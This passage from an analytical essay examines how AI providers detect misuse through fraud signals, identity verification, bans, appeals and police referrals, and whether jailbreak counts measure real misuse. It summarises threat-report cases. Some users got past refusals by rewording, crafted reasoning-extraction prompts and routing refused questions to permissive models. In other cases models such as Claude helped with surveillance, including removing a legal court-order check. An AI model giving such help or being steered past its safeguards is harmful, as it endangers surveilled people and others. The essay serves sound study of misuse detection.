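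odds of fraud = (1 ÷ 499) × 18 × 18 × …, with one 18 for each signal.

The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one. With two signals, the odds are 324 ÷ 499, or about 0.65, so the probability is 0.65 ÷ 1.65, or about 39%. The table is based on the same assumption as before, that each signal appears for 90% of fraudsters and 5% of honest users.

| Signals present | Odds of fraud | Chance of fraud | Fraudsters with all these signals | Honest users with all these signals |
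|---|---|---|---|---|
| None checked | 0.002 | 0.2% | 2 | 998 |
| One | 0.036 | 3.5% | 1.8 | 49.9 |
| Two | 0.65 | 39% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Three | 11.7 | 92% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

A provider that waits for all three signals misses 27% of the fraudsters, whereas one that acts on a single signal misses 10% but also acts against 50 honest people.

The calculation also depends on the signals being independent, and real ones overlap. A plumber who has moved abroad may log in from one country, pay with a card from another and write in two languages, which could count as three signals with a single innocent cause. If 30% of the honest users who show the first signal also show the second, instead of 5%, and the figure for fraudsters stays at 90%, the second signal multiplies the odds of fraud by only 3. The chance of fraud after both signals is then about 10%, not 39%.

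A second classifier that reads the same messages may add little, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. Evidence from outside the company is less likely to share those mistakes.

### From a tip to a ban in the Central African Republic

Anthropic started an internal review of the operator who wrote for Radio Lengo Songo after receiving a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

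The review led to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Most of the text in the account looked like the work of a local journalist. But All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the radio station in 2017, which made even an ordinary script for it look suspicious.

Other material in the account was suspicious even to someone with no background knowledge. The operator told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, kept updated information on opposition politicians, and forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry.

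Anthropic then linked the account's operator to Politology, a Wagner influence unit that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken control of in late 2023. It concluded that the operator was probably the unit's local media coordinator. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detection based on their behaviour.

The researchers who supplied the tip also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Their confirmation is independent of Anthropic's records, but it is weaker than confirmation from someone new would be because they raised the original suspicion. Anthropic does not publish the evidence for the link to Politology or any dates that would show how long the investigation took.

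The case shows the value of outside researchers and reflects less well on Anthropic's own detection. The account was full of forged government letters, which gave plenty of signs that automated systems could have detected, and the station was broadcasting the operator's material every day. Yet the review started with a tip. Anthropic usually does better. Its own detection and investigations led it to seven of the nine influence operations in the September report, and tips led it to the other two.

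### What companies can tell each other

The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its platform. Anthropic looked for similar activity and found the Kenyan operator who was ordering tweets in batches of 50. A provider that watched only its own service might have counted that user's disappearance as a success.

OpenAI observed in its February 2026 report that abuse seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation. A chatbot provider may see propaganda while somebody is drafting it but can't follow the text once it leaves the chat. A social network usually sees the posts only once they are circulating, and it may not know that one person ordered them all.

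Details that are of little use to one company can help another. Anthropic gave other companies the technical identifier that linked the French advertising firm's 70 news sites, along with a sample of the sites and their accounts on X. A social network could use these to look for accounts that Anthropic missed. In cyber cases, Anthropic publishes traces of the malware so that possible victims can check their computers for the same traces.

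Signals shared between companies can overlap, just as other evidence can. If two companies suspect someone because of the same tip, their agreement adds no evidence. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly reports a user to the others, that user could lose access to several services at once.

### What a ban does not stop

A ban can end an operation that depends on a steady supply of text, at least until its operators find another supplier, which may happen quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer had also set up the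 platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

Anthropic does not say that these scientists meant harm, and work on the virus could lead to a vaccine. But the case shows that a ban does little to stop someone who has customers to serve and can switch to another model.

Account-level detection also relies on each account belonging to one customer. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another case, an account that was used to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a pattern across its requests would not have described any one customer.

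Finished software is even harder to deal with. Banning the consultant in Mali did not affect the surveillance platform, "Lakana 360", because it runs on the intelligence agency's own computers. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators. It can also recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register.

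Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures, so removing the check could put people in danger.

Providers have to detect a project like this while somebody is still building the software. The request to remove a legal safeguard from a surveillance system was an opportunity to do so, because its purpose was much easier to recognise than that of a database query.

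### Checking the person instead of the request

Providers can also ask some users to prove who they are before giving them more help. OpenAI introduced this for security work in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to stop attackers have also obstructed honest work.

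In April, OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers who passed the most thorough checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that the company should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". The company wants to grant access using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to make these decisions increasingly automatic.

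Suppose that 1,000 people ask a provider for code that exploits a security flaw, and 200 of them are criminals. If the provider requires verification, and 80% of the honest applicants pass but only 2% of the criminals do, it ends up serving 640 honest users and 4 criminals. Verification reduces the share of criminals from 20% to 0.6%, but it also shuts out 160 honest people.

Anthropic's scheme has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

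| Level | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

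Free-plan users are not eligible. An individual must show a government identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and can get only the lowest level of access. A freelance penetration tester therefore cannot get Red Team Access as an individual, even though it exists for penetration testing. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules favour established firms over newcomers, who may be just as honest.

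An organisation's location and customers also affect whether it gets access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October 2026, lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including doubts about its identity, the legal environment where it works, and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It reviews every application for the highest level together with the US government, which may worry a power company in a country that has poor relations with the US.

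OpenAI's checks have also become stricter. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, sign in with a hardware-backed passkey. Members without a passkey return to the ordinary level of access. Verification makes an account more valuable to thieves, and the passkey requirement addresses that weakness. IT Brief New Zealand adds that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

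Verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal their intent, so the programmes keep other safeguards. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

In biology, Anthropic wants verified access to depend partly on the user's institution. The chikungunya application worried investigators more because a military institute would carry out the research. But institutions are a crude signal. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science that a ban on those institutions would also block.

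### Who reads the conversations

To judge an account, an investigator has to look at what its owner wrote. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an honest user's conversations are just as private after a classifier flags them.

Going by the calculation above, staff who read every account with one signal would read the conversations of 50 honest people to find fewer than two fraudsters. Waiting for a second, independent signal would reduce the 50 to between two and three. Better automated screening therefore protects privacy as well as saving work, although it also means that software examines everybody.

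Keeping conversations also creates the risk that governments will ask for them. OpenAI (2026) states that it discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026, almost twice as many. Anthropic received only two in the second half of 2025. These numbers are very small compared with the number of users, but they do not include police searches of suspects' own phones and computers.

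If a provider keeps no records of users' conversations, it has none to hand over, but it also has much less evidence for recognising a fraudster who sends one harmless-looking request a day. Providers therefore have to decide how much user privacy and how much abuse detection to give up.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months.

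| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans does not measure harmful use, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account in an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeal*. The company does not break down the totals by reason, so the eightfold rise does not show that fraud surged.

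The appeals do not provide an error rate either, because most banned users never appealed. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans in that period, but if the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts may have been disposable, but it could still be far above 42,000. The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is a bad sign, though it might also mean that Anthropic has become more willing to correct its mistakes.

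OpenAI's transparency page has no total for bans. The company reports EU enforcement separately, but those figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company classes warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content.

Mistaken suspensions can affect many people at once. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an unspecified number of users and restored their access within about three hours, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Individual mistakes may take longer to correct. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer of three years says they lost their account later that month and got only automated replies to every appeal.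 Nobody has verified this complaint, and a fraudster could write the same one.

No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site, argues that every banned user should get a real review, a real reason and a way back. It points out that a public post can sometimes make a company reconsider, which does not help people without an audience. The demand for a human review is reasonable, at least for paying customers who depend on the service for work. Giving a full reason is harder, because a precise list of the signals behind a ban would also help the next fraudster. A provider could still name the rule it thinks the user broke.

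### Reports to the police

Some of what providers find is serious enough to report, and the decision is simplest when the material is illegal for anyone to possess. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known images. Reports about what a user may be planning require much more judgement.

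In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, told the Canadian government that the reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company then required for a referral to police. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account.

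OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria and will now consider a referral even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

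O'Leary also argued that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. The arithmetic supports that concern, because planned killings are much rarer than fraud. If one user in a million is planning an attack, three independent signals, each as strong as those in the fraud example, would raise the chance that a user is an attacker to only about 0.6%. A provider that reported everyone with all three signals would report about 170 innocent people for each real attacker. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress for whom a visit from armed police could be dangerous.

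That is a reason for careful human review, but not for failing to report threats, since a single missed case can lead to many deaths. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether its new criteria strike a better balance. Its transparency page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026 but doesn't say how many reports OpenAI made to the police about planned violence.

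## Whether counting jailbreaks misstates misuse

Providers publish how many accounts they ban, and researchers who test safeguards publish how often jailbreaks succeed. Whether jailbreak figures can measure how much harm people do with chatbots depends on what those figures count and how often jailbreaks appear in documented cases of misuse.

### What a count of jailbreaks measures

A success rate is the share of attempts in a test that make a model produce something it should have withheld. It depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. The International AI Safety Report's figure, that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, corresponds to a chance of only about 7% per attempt if the attempts are independent:

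1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

A company could accurately advertise such a model as resisting 93% of attacks, while a critic could object just as accurately that it fails half the time. Neither figure measures how many people attack the model outside the test or what they do with its answers.

A low success rate can also come before a large attack. Anthropic describes an AI lab that wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers. The lab sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, which would count as a good score, but some techniques worked, and the lab used them in a larger campaign.

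Counting the jailbreak prompts shared online measures how many are available, which is a poor guide to how often people use them. In January 2025, Google reported only a handful of cases in which hackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini. The count can also include thousands of copies of a prompt that no longer works on any current model, while missing a private prompt that an underground service like Xanthorox relies on.

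Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The number of reports depends on how many people look and how much the company pays them. Somebody who reports a jailbreak for a reward has usually hurt nobody, and the company can then fix the problem, so a rising count may accompany a safer product. Criminals can also collect bounties. One hacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 in bounties from two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. Those bounties were for ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks, but both would look like security successes in any count of reported flaws.

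### Counting incidents in the news

Researchers have to start from incidents to count people harmed, or at least people trying to do harm. The best-known early attempt is *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues, half of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and added a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases.

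Two of the researchers independently read each report and identified the tactics used, then settled disagreements by discussion. They divided the tactics into those that exploit what a system can do, such as using a cloned voice to impersonate someone, and those that attack the system itself, such as jailbreaking. A case could have several tactics, and the breakdown by goal contains 249 of them.

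Nearly nine in ten of the 249 cases exploited ordinary capabilities. Only 30 were attacks on a system, and 28 of those were research demonstrations, including all four jailbreaks. The other two were a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data and a chatbot offered without content restrictions. Neither involved tricking a chatbot with safeguards into answering.

These figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks, though they seem to support the claim strongly. A journalist who reports on a fake video of a politician sees the video, not the prompt that produced it. If its maker had to get past a refusal, the article would probably not mention it, and the case would count as impersonation. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks may go unreported and that the true number of attacks may be higher. They also define "jailbreaking" narrowly, as removing a model's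 restrictions completely, and classify a trick that works on a single query as prompt injection. Adding the 11 prompt injections raises the total to 15, but those were all research too.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It predates the agents in recent threat reports, and only 78 of the 258 links the researchers recorded between tactics and media involved text, fewer than involved images. Its most lasting finding may be that some troubling uses, such as flooding the web with low-quality articles, were neither openly malicious nor clearly against the tools' rules.

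Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Marchal and colleagues describe them as broad in scope and focused on risks and harms, not on how people exploited a tool. They can show that someone lost money to a scammer who used a fake voice, for example, but counting jailbreaks would require a record of how the scammer got the voice.

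### Google's changing picture

Google's threat reports give a more direct view of users, since the company can see what people ask Gemini. Google Cloud summarised the January 2025 findings as hackers using Gemini mostly for productivity gains. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found hackers deploying new malware in active operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by Larsen, a member of the Google team, lists among the report's main findings that hackers were "social engineering" models by posing as students in a security contest. This capture-the-flag story is a jailbreak only in the broad sense.

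The next report, in February 2026, covered the last quarter of 2025 and again found productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, state-backed groups also used AI to research publicly known vulnerabilities. Google (2026) said it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models" by such groups, though private companies frequently tried to extract its models' capabilities. This does not prove that state hackers do not jailbreak chatbots, because lying to one about entering a contest may not count as a "direct attack".

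In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers moving to an industrial scale, drawing on its own research, activity on Gemini and break-in investigations by Mandiant, a Google subsidiary. A later tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers Gemini and other companies' tools. This breadth is useful but makes the reports hard to combine into one trend, because chat records show what people asked for, whereas a break-in investigation starts with an attack that reached a victim. Words such as "mostly" also do not give the share of misuse that involved a jailbreak.

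### A tally of 56 published cases

Threat reports that describe individual cases allow a rough count. The tally below uses OpenAI's reports from October 2025 and February 2026 and Anthropic's from September 2026. Each case with its own heading is one entry, which gives 14 from OpenAI and 42 from Anthropic. Entries differ in size because a heading can cover one person or scam networks in three countries. The tally excludes a group that sold fake access to Claude because Anthropic does not describe Claude helping it.

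Each entry has one of five codes. Four are the routes to harmful help: a harmless-looking request, an openly harmful one, a refusal overcome by rewording or deception, and a prompt crafted to defeat a safeguard. The fifth is "not stated", for cases where the company does not make clear what the requests revealed or how the user got the help. Four rules settle the doubtful cases:

- A case that fits several routes gets the one closest to a jailbreak, which makes the test harder for the claim.
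- Requests with a plausible scientific or business use count as harmless-looking.
- Splitting up a project counts as overcoming a refusal if the company says it was meant to hide the purpose or describes it as a way around the safeguards.
- Using a false location to open an account does not count, because it deceives the company about who is connecting but does not get a refused answer out of the model.

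| Source and type of case | Harmless-looking | Openly harmful | Refusal overcome | Crafted prompt | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Korean-language accounts; "Phish and Scripts"; scam networks | Chinese surveillance proposals | Russian-speaking developer | | "Stop News"; "Nine—emdash Line" |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | "Silver Lining Playbook" | "Date Bait"; "False Witness"; "Trolling Stone"; "Fish Food"; "cyber special operations" | | | "No Bell" |
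| Anthropic: hacking | | | | | Russian spies; ShinyHunters affiliates; Chinese-speaking group; hotel-booking hackers; French-speaking activist |
| Anthropic: influence | | Iranian state bodies; Bangladesh; exiled Iranian opposition; Kenya; United Arab Emirates | Central African Republic; Malaysia | | French news sites; Russian state media |
| Anthropic: surveillance | | Uyghurs in Syria; religious leaders; news briefings; Mali; US navy | "Stability maintenance"; Iranian malware developer | | S2T; Iranian security units; profiling of Israelis |
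| Anthropic: weapons | | Moscow procurement; microwave weapons | Yemeni rockets; anti-torpedo system; drone swarm; air-defence targeting | | |
| Anthropic: biology | Bird flu; orthopoxviruses; venoms; toxins | | Chikungunya | | |
| Anthropic: scams | Dating apps | | | | |
| Anthropic: copying of models | | | | Alibaba; Moonshot; DeepSeek | Zhipu; Xiaomi; SenseTime and MiniMax |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 16 |

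"Silver Lining Playbook" is a good example of the first column. Users probably based in China had ChatGPT draft emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI suspected they were trying to recruit intelligence sources, but said the requests sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment invitations.

The purpose was much plainer in "Fish Food", where a user asked for edits to a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. In "Trolling Stone", a user wanted help following instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The operator from the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a standing file describing a coordinated operation to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", then had it write testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

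In the "stability maintenance" case, Claude refused to process a weekly report for users linked to Chinese public security. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for officials to "control" through measures including coercive interviews and close monitoring. Anthropic does not quote the second prompt. The user may have reworded the request, insisted or used a crafted jailbreak, so the coding gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

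The three crafted-prompt cases all involve companies copying Claude's capabilities. Alibaba, for example, added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's campaign. These jailbreaks are unusual because the companies wanted training material rather than help hurting someone, so the table below gives results with and without the six copying cases.

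| Cases and definition | No jailbreak reported | Share if every "not stated" case involved a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases without copying, narrow | 50 (100%) | 74% |
| 50 cases without copying, broad | 40 (80%) | 54% |
| All 56 cases, narrow | 53 (95%) | 66% |
| All 56 cases, broad | 43 (77%) | 48% |

A count of jailbreaks would miss all 50 cases of the kind people usually associate with this subject under the narrow definition, and 40 of them under the broad one. The broad count would still miss 27 if every unexplained case was a jailbreak. Even if 37 randomly chosen cases contained no narrow jailbreak, the true share of narrow jailbreaks could still be as high as about 8%, and these cases are far from random.

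The broad figures also depend on how one reads Anthropic's general remarks. Anthropic says that the users in every surveillance case "attempted to circumvent controls designed to detect such misuse", and that those in the biology cases tried to obscure the purpose of their research. The tally is based on the descriptions of individual cases rather than these remarks, because hiding from detection is different from overcoming a refusal. If all 15 of these cases counted as jailbreaks, the share of cases without a jailbreak would fall from 80% to 56%.

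The cases give less support to the other half of the claim, that each task looked benign. Twice as many are in the openly harmful column as in the harmless-looking one. This is partly because a single revealing request is enough to move a case under the coding rules. "Date Bait", for example, also involved adverts and translations that looked harmless. Another reader might move "False Witness", where the most suspicious requests were for forged credentials, into the first column. But it would be hard to argue that all 18 cases consisted only of innocent requests.

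### Cases chosen by the companies

Providers decide which cases to publish, and this could distort the tally in either direction. Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases. People who go to great lengths to deceive a model are more notable than people who ask for a translation, so jailbreaks may be overrepresented. A blocked request can also alert investigators, as it did in the chikungunya case. But a jailbreak that gets past both the model and the investigators will never appear in a report.

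Of the 50 cases, 10 involved jailbreaks in the broad sense and 40 had none reported. For jailbreaks to make up half of the underlying misuse, this second effect would have to make them four times as hard to catch as other misuse. That is possible for skilled hackers, but less plausible for scam centres and propaganda offices, which send large numbers of similar requests.

The companies also benefit from saying that their models refused. OpenAI said its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, but it was describing the cyber cases in its October report, and the statement would not be true of the cases it published four months later. Users overcame a refusal in one of OpenAI's 14 cases, compared with 9 of the 36 Anthropic cases that do not concern copying. Refusals by Anthropic's models may be easier to overcome. But Anthropic also reported on weapons, where users had more reason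 to hide what they were doing, and it may have been more candid.

Both companies have published unflattering details. Anthropic admits that in one of the "stability maintenance" operations Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention, a detail that a company wanting only to look good would have left out.

Omissions are a bigger concern than false statements, because a provider has little reason to advertise a successful jailbreak and a detailed description could help others repeat it. They are most serious for hacking, where Anthropic does not explain how any of the five groups got Claude to take part. It did explain this for the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers lied about who they were and split up their tasks. If all five groups did the same, the share of cases without a jailbreak in the broad sense would fall from 80% to 70%.

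### Abuse on models without safeguards

Threat reports contain only a few details about what people do with models they run themselves, such as that the Chinese developer of the air-defence targeting software ran one on an internal network alongside Claude.

If researchers could count the abuse of models that never refuse, the share of misuse that jailbreak counts miss would rise, because nobody needs to jailbreak those models. Including these cases would not strengthen the idea that abusers send harmless-looking requests, and may well undermine it, because people with an unguarded model have no reason to disguise what they want.

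### Whether refusals explain the harmless requests

Abusers may send harmless-looking requests because they know that a chatbot will refuse harmful ones. If so, jailbreaks are rare partly because the safeguards work, and if a company relaxed its safeguards because it saw few jailbreaks, abusers would soon change what they ask for.

There is good evidence that refusals change what people do. After ChatGPT refused to write malicious programs, the Russian-speaking developer asked for building blocks instead. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

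Zhipu's response also shows the limits of deterrence, since a user refused by one model can turn to another. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Its posts attracted almost no attention, but nobody knows whether ChatGPT's help would have made them more popular. Even if a project continues, a refusal achieves something when it sends the user to a worse tool.

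Refusals explain why users make harmless-looking requests better for some kinds of misuse than for others. A malware developer would presumably prefer a finished program to separate parts, so a request for parts suggests that refusals influenced it. But a scammer who wants a message in Indonesian would ask for the same translation even if the model refused nothing. In scams and much propaganda, a harmless-looking request gets users everything they need.

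Researchers could test this by comparing what similar people ask of guarded and unguarded models. If scammers mostly ask both for translations, refusals don't explain why their requests are innocent. The fraud study by Mai and colleagues suggests that refusals do matter for more technical help, because models retrained not to refuse gave usable material much more often. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the study cannot show what criminals would choose to ask.

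### Rare harms that outweigh common ones

A tally gives a weapons programme the same weight as a batch of tweets. Suppose that jailbreaks account for a share j of misuse, and that a case with a jailbreak does r times as much harm as a case without one. The share of all harm that comes from jailbreaks is then

j × r ÷ (j × r + 1 − j).

If 1% of cases involve a jailbreak and each does 100 times as much harm as a case without one, jailbreaks cause about half of the total harm. If 20% do, as in the broad count, each needs to do only four times as much harm to reach half. Nobody has measured how much more harm a jailbreak case does. One successful attack can still be very harmful. Google reported finding an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and it believes AI helped develop the tool. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have prevented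 that by discovering it first.

This objection is strongest in biology. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States had used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan and analyse work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how such viruses adapt to mammals. That knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

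Anthropic's biological classifiers block high-risk work of this kind on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. These mainly helped with data analysis, study design and editing. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained much less than they would have from a stronger model. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, and it does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Still, it is plausible that the classifiers reduced a very large risk without stopping the researcher altogether.

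A jailbreak that defeated those classifiers could matter more than all the scam translations in the threat reports, so it is worth testing how often such attacks succeed even if hardly anyone attempts them.

The other biology cases complicate the objection. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the complete grant application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the project was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. They blocked the chikungunya application, but Claude later wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The operator had presented the code to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

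Only the chikungunya case counts as a jailbreak, and only in the broad sense. Even in the field where misuse could do the most harm, a count of jailbreaks would miss four of the five cases that Anthropic considered serious enough to publish. It would also miss the safeguards' main success, which was that the bird flu researcher moved to weaker models.

### The claim that survives

The evidence does not support the claim that most abuse consists of requests that look harmless individually. Such requests are common in published cases, especially in scams and dual-use science, but in many other cases the user revealed a harmful purpose and the model helped anyway. The claim understates providers' responsibility, because better refusals could prevent some of these failures.

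Most published misuse of guarded chatbots involves no reported jailbreak, so the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much people misuse them. This is very well supported if "jailbreak" means only a crafted prompt. It is less certain under the broad definition, because the majority would be slim if every case the companies did not fully explain were a jailbreak. The finding also does not show which misuse does the most damage, so it is no reason to stop testing for jailbreaks.

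Providers could remove much of the uncertainty with little effort. They have the conversations, so for every published case they could state whether the model refused anything, what the user did next and what help the user finally received, without printing the prompts. Those three facts would resolve most of the 16 "not stated" entries and would distinguish models that lacked the context to detect harm from models that detected it and helped anyway.
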